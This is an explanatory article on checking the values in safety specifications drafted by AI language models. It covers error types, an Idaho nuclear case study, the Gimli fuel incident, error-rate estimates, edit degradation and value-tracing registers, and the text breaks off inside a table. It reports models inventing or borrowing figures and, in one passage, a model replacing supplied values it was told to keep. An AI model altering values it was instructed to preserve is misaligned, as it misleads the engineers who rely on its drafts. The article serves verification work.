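# Finding numerical and technical errors in long AI-drafted safety specifications

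## What a safety specification contains and how its details go wrong

A safety specification is a standard, technical rule or safety analysis whose values people rely on to prevent injury or death. A technician sets a relief valve to the pressure given in the specification, or a builder spaces the bars of a balcony rail to its dimensions, usually without recalculating the values. A long specification contains thousands of numbers, conditions and references, and specialists have traditionally spent weeks or months writing one. An AI language model can now produce a draft in about a day, but someone still has to verify that every figure in it is right.

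An engineering standard covers a whole class of product, such as pressure vessels or ladders, and is usually written by a committee of a standards body. A technical rule is similar but legally binding (the US Department of Transportation has planned to draft some of its rules with language models). A safety analysis covers a single installation. It describes the plant and what could go wrong, and gives the argument that the protections are sufficient, which a regulator reads before the plant may run. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes, in a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, the preliminary version used for nuclear facilities under the US Department of Energy. This version covers the facility as designed, including its safety systems, the hazards and possible accidents, and the plan for managing safety.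 A fuller analysis of the facility as built follows before operators take it over.

### The parts of a requirement

Whether a provision in a safety specification is binding often depends on a single word, such as "shall" or "should". ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, tells people who draft its standards to use "shall" for requirements and the imperative for instructions. Government rules often use "must" where a standard uses "shall". Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, explain that "shall" permits no deviation, while "should" only recommends one possibility among several. They add that if a claim reaches court, a judge may still hold that a company knew of relevant content that was not a requirement and had to observe it. Even so, a drafter who changes "shall" to "should" removes a duty that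 an inspector could simply have enforced.

A standard for small pressure vessels might contain the sentence "Above 50 °C, the relief valve shall open at 9 bar ± 0.3 bar in the test of clause 7.3." The ± 0.3 bar is a tolerance, the amount by which the real value may differ from the stated one, so a valve that opens anywhere from 8.7 to 9.3 bar passes. A limit is a boundary that a quantity may not cross, and its exact wording matters because "at most 12 bar" allows 12 bar while "less than 12 bar" does not. The mention of clause 7.3 is a cross-reference within the document, whereas a normative reference points to another document. If the bolts "shall conform to" another standard, the relevant requirements of that standard, including its numbers, also become binding, and it matters which edition the writer meant.

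A checkable item is one number, unit, tolerance, condition, obligation word or cross-reference that a reader can judge right or wrong. The sentence about the relief valve has six: "shall", the number 9, the unit bar, the tolerance, the condition "above 50 °C" and the clause number. Splitting the condition into "above", the number and the unit gives eight, so people comparing counts need to agree first on how to split items. A 200-page document with only ten items a page has two thousand.

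### How a language model drafts one

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced a demonstration with the company Everstar, Microsoft and two national laboratories. Everstar's tool, Gordian, converted the preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into sections equivalent to a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It produced the 208-page result in one day, and the department says a team normally needs four to six weeks. The tool also flagged information that a complete application would need but that was missing from the source documents. An expert then reviewed the output for accuracy, consistency and gaps, and the department reports that the output showed "quality, rigor, and depth".

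Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the document was chapter 5 of an application, and that the reviewer found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the usual label for the first issue of an engineering document, which later revisions correct. Neither account gives the number of errors the expert found, so the demonstration provides good evidence about speed but little evidence of how many of the chapter's values were wrong.

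Sinha Roy and colleagues tested a different tool, a pre-release Microsoft product, and describe how it works in enough detail for a reader to trace a number from source to draft.

The team first took its outline from NEI 21-07, a document format from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body. It then wrote a prompt for each heading that specified what belonged there and which source documents to use.

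In the next step, retrieval, software finds passages in the source documents and gives them to the language model before it writes. The tool split the sources into chunks with a baseline size of 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an overlap of 180 tokens, so that a definition near the edge of a chunk would not be cut off. It then ranked the chunks by how well they matched the prompt, using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that roughly capture its meaning. In the baseline setting, the tool took at most four matching chunks from each document and discarded any below 80% relevance.

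The model writes from excerpts, and the settings determine which numbers those excerpts contain. When the team lowered the relevance threshold to 20%, the draft included features that many nuclear plants have, such as a secondary control centre, but that had no clear basis in this plant's documents. At 100%, the draft followed its sources closely but omitted the explicit wind and snow loads. The embedding model could not process tables or images, so the draft lacked parameters that the sources gave in tables, as reviewers noticed.

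Then the tool writes section by section. Several agents, which are instances of the language model with different instructions, divide the work. One researches, one writes, one reviews, and an orchestrator coordinates them. The writing agent summarizes a section, drafts it, and then extends it in further passes. Working on one section at a time leaves room for detail, but it also means that nothing in the writing step ensures that a pressure value in one section matches the value given for the same pressure forty pages later.

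Assembly joins the sections into one document and should include a check across sections. The Microsoft tool had one, but it was not working at the time. Reviewers found inconsistencies between sections, acronyms defined as if for the first time in several places, leftover prompt instructions and fragments of conversation between the agents. The language model was GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, and Sinha Roy and colleagues blame it for many of the faults in style and technical depth. A newer model should do much better on both. But if retrieval never delivers a value, a better model can only leave the gap, flag it or guess.

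Gordian also works by retrieval, and its output cites the sources. According to Nuclear News, experts wrote "skill modules" for it, which are sets of instructions that govern each step. They direct the tool to state only what a source supports, match each section to the right regulation, and run self-checks. Even so, a department spokesperson said the tool needed refinement in distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range.

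### How an entry goes wrong

The table sorts the errors into eleven types. All the examples are invented and come from the same imaginary pressure vessel standard.

| Type of error | Correct entry | Entry in the draft | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Relief valve opens at 12 bar | 14 bar | Against the source |
| Factor of ten | Leak rate at most 0.05 litres an hour | 0.5 litres an hour | Against the source, unless the result is absurd |
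| Wrong unit | Tighten bolts to 45 newton-metres | 45 foot-pounds, about a third tighter | Against the source; mixed unit systems are a clue |
| Reversed or dropped tolerance | Wall 8 mm, up to 0.5 mm thicker, never thinner | Up to 0.5 mm thinner, never thicker | Against the source; a dropped tolerance sometimes leaves a visible gap |
| "Less than" for "at most" | Fill at a rate of at most 2 bar a minute | Less than 2 bar a minute | Against the source |
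| Lost condition | 12 bar up to 50 °C, 9 bar above that | 12 bar | Against the source |
| "Must" or "shall" weakened to "should" | The operator shall close the inlet before opening the hatch | The operator should close it | Against the source |
| Missing or wrong clause in a cross-reference | Test as in clause 7.3 | Clause 7.9, which does not exist, or 7.2, which is about paint | On the page |
| Value from another design | Test pressure 18 bar | 30 bar, the figure for a larger vessel | Against the source |
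| Table and text disagree | Inspect every 12 months | 12 months in the text, 24 in the table | On the page, though only the source settles which is right |
| Omitted requirement | Retest the vessel after any fire | Nothing | Against the source, or against a template that lists the topic |

Only the faulty cross-reference and the clash between table and text show up reliably in the draft itself. ISO's drafting guidance addresses the second of these, asking writers to check that text, tables, figures and formulae agree. But a draft can pass that check if it gives the same wrong pressure for a relief valve, such as 14 bar, everywhere. A wrong value can read as naturally as a right one, and a careful reader without the source document has nothing to check it against.

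The Idaho case study gives real examples. The design document set a leak limit for the containment building of 5,500 cubic centimetres a second, but the draft from the Microsoft tool gave 10,500, which no source supported. In the same tool's draft chapter for a test facility that takes reactors of up to 20 megawatts, a reviewer objected to a thermal power of 600 megawatts. That figure probably came from larger reactors of the same family. The chapter also included boric acid control, which is used in other types of reactor. Some values, such as the shutdown margin (how far the control system can hold the reactor below a chain reaction), were missing from the sources because nobody had settled them yet, and a draft should mark these as gaps.

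Gordian's difficulty with limits and ranges is harder to catch than a wrong figure. Suppose the vessel normally runs between 6 and 9 bar and must never exceed 12. If a draft gives 12 bar as the top of the normal range, the number and unit both match the source, and the draft could cite the right page. Anyone who checks by searching the source for "12 bar" will find it and approve the figure. The checker also has to compare what the number refers to in the draft and in the source.

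### The fuel figure on Flight 143

A figure from the proper source can also be wrong for the job. On 23 July 1983, Air Canada Flight 143, a new Boeing 767, left Montreal for Edmonton by way of Ottawa with all its fuel gauges blank. The airline's list of permissible defects did not allow departure in that condition. After a series of misunderstandings, Captain Pearson believed the flight was legal as long as someone measured the fuel by hand.

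Technicians measured the depth of the fuel with measuring sticks and looked up the volume in litres. To convert this to kilograms for the flight plan, they used a factor supplied by the fueller, 1.77, which is the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds. That was correct for most of Air Canada's fleet, which still used pounds, but the 767 used kilograms, for which the factor is about 0.8. Lockwood, the judge who led the inquiry, reconstructed the calculation in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (1985).

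| Step | As the crew probably worked it | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on board | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 (pounds, mistaken for kilograms) | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Still needed to reach 22,300 kg | 8,703 | 16,120 kg |
| Litres to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 | 16,120 × 2.2 ÷ 1.77 = 20,036 |

The fueller suggested rounding up to 5,000 litres. The aircraft needed four times that.

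Two technicians and the first officer worked on the sum together. One of the technicians, Ouellet, had an idea that the result had to be roughly halved to give kilograms, but he did not know the exact figure, ran out of paper and left the others to finish. Pearson checked the longhand working with his flight computer, a kind of circular slide rule, and told them it looked "mathematically correct". The arithmetic was correct for the factor they had used. In Ottawa the crew asked for another measurement. Technicians there reported 11,430 litres, a fueller from a different company supplied the factor 1.78, and Pearson arrived at a little over 20,000. This was about the number he expected, but it was in pounds, equal to roughly 9,250 kilograms.

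Both engines stopped on the way to Edmonton. Pearson, who was also a glider pilot, landed the aircraft without power on a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone on board got out safely.

Lockwood calls the explanation of a "metric mix-up" simplistic and inaccurate, and the inquiry's findings support that view. The wrong conversion factor led to the fuel shortage because the safeguards that should have caught the error had already failed. Working gauges would have revealed the shortage, and the aircraft would have stayed on the ground if the crew had obeyed the list of permissible defects. Air Canada had not trained pilots or technicians to do the conversion, or clearly assigned it to anyone, and its fuelling procedures contained no cross-check.

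The factor could still have been questioned, because it had the wrong name. The industry called it "specific gravity", which properly means the density of a substance relative to water. Jet fuel is lighter than water, so its specific gravity has to be below 1 and could not have been 1.77. The airline's flight manual had the correct figure, 0.80. Another crew had fuelled the same aircraft correctly in Edmonton that morning, because the fueller there did such conversions regularly and Captain Weir knew from experience that the factor should be around 0.8. Pearson repeated the multiplication without knowing what the factor should be. By the time Lockwood reported, Air Canada had removed the words "specific gravity" from its fuel form.

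### Terms for checking

The Ottawa measurement was a second check, but it was hardly independent. A check is independent if its chance of missing an error does not depend on what the author or an earlier checker did. In Ottawa, the same captain used the same kind of factor and had the Montreal result in mind. In engineering, design verification is a formal procedure in which someone who did not do the work confirms that a design or its documents are correct. Using a new person helps, but the error can pass again if that person works from the same faulty figure.

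To check a long document, the checker needs a register, a table that lists every checkable item with its location and source. An alert is an item that a check marks as possibly wrong, and a false alarm is an alert on a correct item. Suppose a draft has 40 errors and a check raises 50 alerts, 30 for real errors and 20 false alarms. The detection rate, the share of errors that the check finds, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The precision, the share of alerts that point to real errors, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the author corrects all 30 errors found and no further check follows, the released document still contains the other 10.

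The example is easy because it starts from a known total of 40. Nobody knows the total for a real draft, so if a check raises few alerts, the document may be clean or the check may have missed most of the errors. One way to tell which is to plant errors in a copy of the document and count how many the check finds.

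## Estimating how many errors an AI draft contains

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for AI-drafted standards. To measure one, someone who understands the equipment would have to trace every value in a finished draft to its source and count the wrong ones, which means thousands of comparisons. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models review Chinese national standards. The researchers planted 7,306 errors in 488 documents because natural errors take a lot of work to collect and label. They chose how many errors to plant, so the average of 15 per document doesn't indicate how many a real draft contains.

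An estimate therefore has to rest on measurements of related tasks. Some of these tasks are similar to drafting a specification, but none of the measurements gives an error rate that a checker could use without adjustment.

### The Idaho chapter

The Idaho National Laboratory case study is the most detailed published account of an AI-drafted safety analysis. The team generated one chapter, which described the plant and site in general terms and summarized the safety case. It covered a hypothetical reactor to be tested at a real facility, built inside the containment of an old experimental reactor. The team compared the Microsoft tool with two chatbots, varied the tool's retrieval settings, and asked nuclear safety analysts to review the whole chapter.

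The team compared the Microsoft tool with the chatbots on one section, "Major Structures", chosen because it contains many technical facts. The Microsoft tool ran on GPT-4o, ChatGPT on GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and Claude on Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026). All three received prompts in the same form, and the team scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (fully meets expectations).

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
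|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The leak limit illustrates the difference in correctness. The GPT-4o tool nearly doubled it, while both newer models gave the right figure and the right test pressure. ChatGPT got full marks for factual correctness despite leaving out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. That score evidently covers only what the text includes, and the omission counted under technical semantics.

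Text that earns full marks can also contain unresolved details. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote Claude's description of the protection system as an example of good technical detail. It gives "2-out-of-4" voting logic, in which the reactor shuts down when any two of four channels detect trouble, but later lists only three channels, A, B and C. Someone verifying the section would have to find out whether the mismatch comes from the design documents or there is a fourth channel somewhere else.

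The analysts who reviewed the whole chapter saw only the GPT-4o tool's version, which contained both the 600-megawatt figure and the boric acid control. The newer models would probably have made fewer such errors, but nobody had them write the chapter. The analysts also complained that the draft contained few numerical parameters, which limits how many numerical errors it could contain.

Sinha Roy and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative. They had no approved document in the same format to compare the chapter with, and the tool produces different text each time it runs. They don't report how many values the chapter contains or how many are wrong, so readers can't calculate an error rate from their scores.

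The analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write such a document by hand. The study later calls this reduction "demonstrated", but nobody timed the work. The real saving could be larger, because the prompts were written by people who don't specialize in nuclear safety. It could also be smaller if tracing every value takes longer than the analysts expected. The study gives no separate time estimate for tracing.

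### Wrong claims in medical answers

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) counted errors in AI answers about four European guidelines for heart disease. These guidelines resemble engineering standards because they contain many numerical limits, and they grade each recommendation by how strongly it binds the doctor.

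GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, in six or seven sentences each. A cheaper model split the answers into single claims and compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. The researchers reviewed all the claims it rejected, and a practising physician confirmed which ones were wrong. They found 59 distinct errors.

| Type of error | Number | Nearest equivalent in a safety specification |
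|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold, dose or boundary | 25 | Wrong value |
| Wrong strength or direction of a recommendation | 14 | "Shall" changed to "should", or the reverse |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | Wrong obligation level |
| Applied to the wrong group of patients | 6 | Lost condition |
| Cites a place in the guideline that does not contain the content | 6 | Wrong cross-reference |

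To find out what the checking model had missed, the physician also reviewed 100 claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. Five were wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that another model had disputed. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The errors were small and easy to miss. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. A blood pressure target excluded 130, which the guideline includes, the same mistake as writing "less than" instead of "at most".

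The 3.2% is the error rate among claims that had already passed a check. To estimate the rate in the answers as first written, one can add the 284 errors that the checking model caught, counting repeats, to the estimated 452 that it missed. This gives about 740 wrong claims out of roughly 14,900, or 5%. The confidence interval is wide, so anything from about 2.5% to 8% is plausible.

I'd expect a better rate from a drafting tool that has the right passage in front of it.

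A claim can also contain several checkable items, so the error rate per item would be lower than the rate per claim. On the other hand, the guidelines are public and GPT-5.4 may have seen them in training, whereas a plant's design documents are usually not public.

Supplying the sources does not remove all errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools that answered questions from a fixed set of documents, and 12 of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. NotebookLM, which retrieves passages and cites them, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, while Gemini and ChatGPT did so in 40% of theirs. The sample is small and the models are more than a year old, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between tools working from the same documents.

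### Damage from repeated editing

Most specifications change after the first draft, and a language model may well make the revisions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured what happens to a correct document when a model edits it repeatedly.

The DELEGATE-52 test uses pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files in order of date. If the model makes no errors, the result matches the original ledger. Each edit takes place in a new session, so the model can't see the original when it reverses the first edit. A program then breaks the original and the result into parts, such as entries and amounts, and calculates a reconstruction score, which measures how similar the two documents are. A score of 100% means that nothing of substance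 has changed.

The researchers ran ten pairs in a row, or 20 interactions, on documents from 52 fields, including crystallography and music notation. The documents were short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, but the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it did not need. Of the 19 models, these are the best three, along with the one used in the Idaho tool:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
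|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 was 50%. Results varied greatly by field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the content almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

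Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000 tokens. A 200-page specification would be perhaps ten times longer than the 10,000-token documents, although a well-designed tool would edit it one section at a time. Removing the unneeded material raised GPT 5.4's score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code, and the models' scores fell by 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 lost only about 3 points. A model that can run code could change one value and leave the rest of the file alone, but these models often wrote out files themselves instead. They also had to process two to five times as much text. Laban and colleagues describe their setup as basic, so a purpose-built editing system might do better.

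About 80% of the total loss came from a few pairs of edits that each lowered the document's score by at least 10 points, while other pairs left the document nearly intact. The weaker models mostly deleted content, but the strongest mostly altered it, and a reader is less likely to notice an altered value than a missing paragraph.

The reconstruction score does not show that 25% of the values in an AI draft are incorrect. It weights fields differently, and for a recipe, ingredients count for 40%, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Losing the tips therefore lowers the score even if every quantity is right, and changing 200 grams of butter to 800 can lower it sharply although only one number is wrong. The score also measures how well a correct document survives 20 edits without human review, whereas a first draft has no correct earlier version to damage. It can also miss errors. If a model does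 the first edit of a pair badly but in a way that is easy to undo, the second edit restores the original and the score stays high.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the experiment a stress test and says production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair because the experiment deliberately left out the checks that a careful organization would use. Scores also rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, with 16 months between the versions tested, so models released since then probably do better still.

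More recent editing tests suggest that the problem persists. In *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), the coding agent Codex passed all ten easy Word tasks and all ten in one medium-difficulty group, but neither it nor the two other systems achieved a strict pass on any of the 50 hard tasks. Many of the files were valid, but the systems had failed to preserve text outside the requested edit in 34, 45 and 49 of them respectively. *DocOps* (2026) likewise found that performance drops substantially when an agent has to keep track of a document over many steps.

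When a language model revises a safety specification, it may introduce errors into values that someone has already verified. A program can compare the two versions and list every change, and any change that nobody asked for is a possible error.

### How often people copy values wrongly

Judging an AI draft fairly requires some idea of how many errors people make in their own documents. Lists of corrections to published standards can give only a minimum, because they include only errors that someone noticed and reported.

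Data entry in medical research gives a better measure of errors in plain copying, because staff often enter the same data twice and software compares the two entries. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports the results of this comparison for four study sites, each with more than a million values.

| Site | Values entered | Wrong values | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
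| Gambissara | 1,432,503 | 212 | 0.015% |
| Madina Fall | 1,475,704 | 400 | 0.027% |
| Dangassa | 1,505,300 | 23,099 | 1.5% |
| Dioro | 1,058,853 | 22,479 | 2.1% |

The worst rate is more than a hundred times the best, even though all four sites belonged to the same project. There is evidently no single human error rate for copying numbers, so an organization that wants to compare an AI draft with its own past work would have to measure that work. The study gives the error rate after correction as zero, but comparing two entries doesn't reveal an error if both contain the same wrong value.

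Writing a specification is also harder than data entry, where the value to copy is already on the form. An author has to decide which value the sentence needs, and may accurately copy the wrong one.

### A planning estimate

Before checking starts, someone has to decide how much effort to plan for, and a simple formula helps. If a document has N checkable items and each has a probability p of being wrong, then

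expected errors = N × p.

The chance that one item is right is 1 − p. If errors occur independently, the chance that two items are both right is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for the whole document

chance of no errors = (1 − p)^N.

Here are the results for a specification with 5,000 items. The three rates are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. Nobody has measured the actual rate for AI-drafted specifications.

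| Assumed error rate | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 2% (1 in 50) | 100 | Practically zero |

The lowest rate in the table is close to that of the two best sites in West Africa, and the highest is close to that of the worst site. Even at the lowest rate, the document is more likely than not to contain an error and has a 26% chance of containing two or more. A 95% chance of an error-free document would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. In the cardiology answers, 5% of claims were wrong, which is higher than any rate in the table, so a cautious planner should also consider rates above 2% if the tool may have written some values from memory.

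Real errors are often not independent. If a model misreads a column heading in a table, every value it takes from that column may be wrong. In the West African data, each person's record at Dangassa had about 1,000 values, with 15 errors on average. If the errors had been independent, almost every record would have contained at least one, but 56% of the records had none, so the errors must have been concentrated in the rest.

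The same can happen in a specification. Suppose the error rate is 0.2%, so 5,000 items have 10 expected errors, but the errors always come in batches of ten. Then one batch is expected, and the chance of a document with no errors rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 37%. The expected number of errors is still 10 because its formula does not depend on independence, so it is safer to use for planning than the chance of a clean document. Since errors can come in batches, a checker who finds one wrong value in a table has good reason to check the whole table.

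A single error rate for the whole document is crude, so it helps to divide the items into groups. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 items come from running text, with an assumed error rate of 0.02%, 800 come from tables, at 1%, and 200 are cross-references, at 2%. The expected errors are 0.8, 8 and 4, or 12.8 in total. The tables have only 16% of the items but more than 60% of the expected errors, so they deserve the most attention. In the Idaho case, the tool could not read tables at all, so a planner would have had good reason to treat their values separately.

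The formula does not count missing requirements, because N includes only items in the draft. Omitting the reactor protection system adds no expected errors, however dangerous the gap. To include omissions, the planner has to count the items that should be in the draft, using the source documents or a template.

An organization can measure a draft's error rate, rather than assume one, by checking a random sample of its items. If 3 of 300 sampled items are wrong, the best estimate is 1%, or 50 errors in a draft of 5,000 items. But with so few errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 10 to 145 errors. A sample of this size can be enough to identify a bad draft, but not to justify leaving the other 4,700 items unchecked.

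## Tracing every value to its source

Someone has to compare every item in a draft with its source to find the individual errors. The register for this work has a row for each item, and each row also records the value printed in the source.

### Building the register

The first step is extraction. A program can find the numbers, units, obligation words and clause references because they follow predictable patterns. Conditions are harder to extract. In "Above 50 °C, the relief valve shall open at 9 bar ± 0.3 bar", a program easily finds the three numbers, but a person or a language model has to record that the 9 bar requirement applies only above 50 °C.

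The checker can test whether extraction missed anything by running a cruder program that marks every digit in the document. Each digit should belong to a row or to a short list of exclusions, such as page numbers. Numbers written as words ("two valves", "twice a year") need a separate search.

The checker then looks up each item and copies the source's value into the row, along with the document, edition and page. A page reference alone doesn't tell a later reader what the checker saw there. These three rows come from the imaginary pressure vessel standard:

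| Quantity and condition | Clause | Draft | Source, edition, page | Value in source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve opening pressure, small vessel, above 50 °C | 5.2 | 9 bar ± 0.3 bar | Valve calculation, ed. 3, p. 14 | 9 bar ± 0.3 bar | Match |
| Test pressure, small vessel | 7.3 | 30 bar | Design data, ed. 2, p. 6 | 18 bar (30 bar is for the large vessel) | Mismatch |
| Longest time between inspections | 9.1 | 12 months | None found | None | No source |

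The 12-month figure may well be right. Perhaps an engineer settled it in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, or the model supplied a typical value. The row stays open until an engineer produces a basis for the figure.

Completing a register of 5,000 items takes 83 hours at one minute a row, so automating the comparison is very tempting.

### Matching the quantity as well as the number

The simplest automatic check searches the sources for each number in the draft. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, show why this fails. They examined numbers in research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but referred to something else. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported an older method's result as the result of the new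 method that was meant to beat it. A search for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported values.

Their own program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the file:

score = shared words ÷ √(different words in both contexts together × words in the paper's context).

The program then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers as decoys. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. To guard against chance matches, the program certifies the original number only if it scores at least 0.12 and outscores every decoy.

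Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 had the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest also had a valid source, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number but not evidence of an error. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognized 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. Among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, the two methods agreed on 52, and 51 of those were right.

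A specification would need a stricter rule. Suppose the draft's context is "small vessel test pressure" and the source's is "large vessel test pressure". They share three of their five distinct words, and the draft's context has four words, so the score is 3 ÷ √(5 × 4) = 0.67, far above the threshold. The program skips whole numbers, but if it accepted them, it could certify the large vessel's 30 bar for the small vessel. The register therefore needs a separate column for the design's name, and that column has to match exactly.

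### Letting the model write values, or locking them

Many mismatches would not arise if a program, rather than the language model, inserted the values. The program can copy them into fields that the model cannot edit, from a database that only authorized people can change.

Models usually copy supplied facts accurately. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models true, false and fictional facts to turn into sentences. On a scale of 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input, the largest models averaged 4.94 for true facts and 4.92 for false ones. But Llama 4 Scout, given 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain and instructed to preserve every value, wrote the real date, 1620. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) cites a similar case in which a model "corrected" an altered drug dosage. In a specification, the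 values most at risk would be unusual ones that an engineer chose deliberately.

Models make more numerical errors when they also have to calculate or select. In *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) generated short sleep reports from 20 people's records. When a program did the calculations and passed the model a short list of facts, 0.7% of the numbers in the reports were wrong on average. When a model made the comparisons with earlier nights, the error rate rose to 16.9%. Even for Sonnet 4.6, the newest model tested, it rose from 0.4% to 17.6%.

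Even when a model can't change the digits, it may still choose which field they come from. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems in which a program inserts the numbers. In one, the model chooses which results fill the template. In the other, a program fixes each claim beforehand, with its source, numbers, direction and permitted strength of wording, and the model writes only the connecting text. Across repeated reports on the same brain scan results, the numbers reported overlapped by 61.1% for the first system and 98.5% for the second.

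The same team had people read summaries of clinical trials. The system in which the model chose the fields reversed the direction of the effect in 17 of the 119 summaries that stated one clearly, for example by reporting an increase as a decrease. The system with fixed claims reversed none of 116. It received the correct direction in advance, so the result shows that fixing a correct claim preserves it. Fan and colleagues note that an error in the underlying record will also appear in the report.

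| Who supplies the value | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes it from retrieved passages | Some reliance on the model's memory | Altered, borrowed and invented values |
| A program inserts it, and the model picks the field | Miscopied digits and units | The wrong field, a lost condition, a reversed relation |
| A program inserts it into a field that an engineer assigned | The wrong choice of field by the model | Errors in the database or the assignment, misleading words around the field, missing requirements |

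For the relief valve, the locked field should hold the whole of "9 bar ± 0.3 bar above 50 °C". If it holds only "9 bar", the model can still drop the condition or write "at least" before the number. The database also needs checking against the original documents, because one wrong entry will be repeated consistently throughout the draft.

Connecting a model to a database does not by itself prevent the model from altering the values it retrieves. Sinha Roy and colleagues linked the Microsoft tool to DeepLynx Nexus, which holds the project's design requirements, and told the research agent to search it before reporting that information was unavailable. The model still wrote out the values itself. None of the study's three evaluations compared drafts with and without the link.

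*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* describes a 2026 tool that lets readers select a claim in an article and see the data behind it. This would spare a checker much of the searching.

### A drafting system that records its evidence

In *From Data to Evidence*, a paper for the PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear describe a system that drafts nuclear licence documents and builds part of the register as it writes. They tried it on the safety analysis report of a small research reactor at Idaho State University, using about 140 source documents.

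The system splits the sources at their headings and records each passage's document name, page, section, processing time and hash. The hash is a short code calculated from the content, so it changes if the content does. A separate list marks each document as active, superseded or general guidance, and the system uses superseded documents only when the active ones lack evidence.

Before drafting a section, the system checks whether it has found passages on each required topic and warns the analyst about topics with none. The language model must then cite a passage for every factual claim and insert a marker wherever evidence is missing. Software scores how similar each sentence is in meaning to the retrieved passages and flags any sentence below 0.30 for human review. A second model can examine the flagged sentences. Finally, a program looks for parameters whose values differ between sections.

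The model drafted 47 sections in about 90 minutes, and six more needed only a statement that the topic did not apply. The draft contained 201 markers for missing information across 28 sections, which is useful because fluent paragraphs could have hidden these gaps. The scan for conflicting parameters found three, including a rated power taken from a design limit that predated an amendment.

The review also found four critical factual errors. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although this reactor uses low-enriched fuel. The system had retrieved general guidance written for other types of reactor. Mandelli and colleagues corrected the errors by directing the search towards this reactor's fuel specifications. They report no unsupported claims after redrafting nine sections, but do not say how many values were checked against the sources, so the pilot gives no error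 rate.

The fuel error also exposes a weakness in the similarity check. A sentence about highly enriched fuel closely resembles a passage on the same subject, even if the passage describes a different reactor. Likewise, "the valve opens at 14 bar" is very similar in meaning to "the valve opens at 12 bar". The check can catch a sentence on a topic that the sources never mention, but a wrong number in an otherwise faithful sentence will probably pass. The citations help more because they take a person directly to the passage, but someone still has to compare the two values.

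### How retrieval loses and borrows values

The Idaho team's tests of the Microsoft tool show how much a draft depends on settings its readers never see. The team repeatedly generated the same section, on the plant's major structures, varying one setting at a time.

| Setting | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
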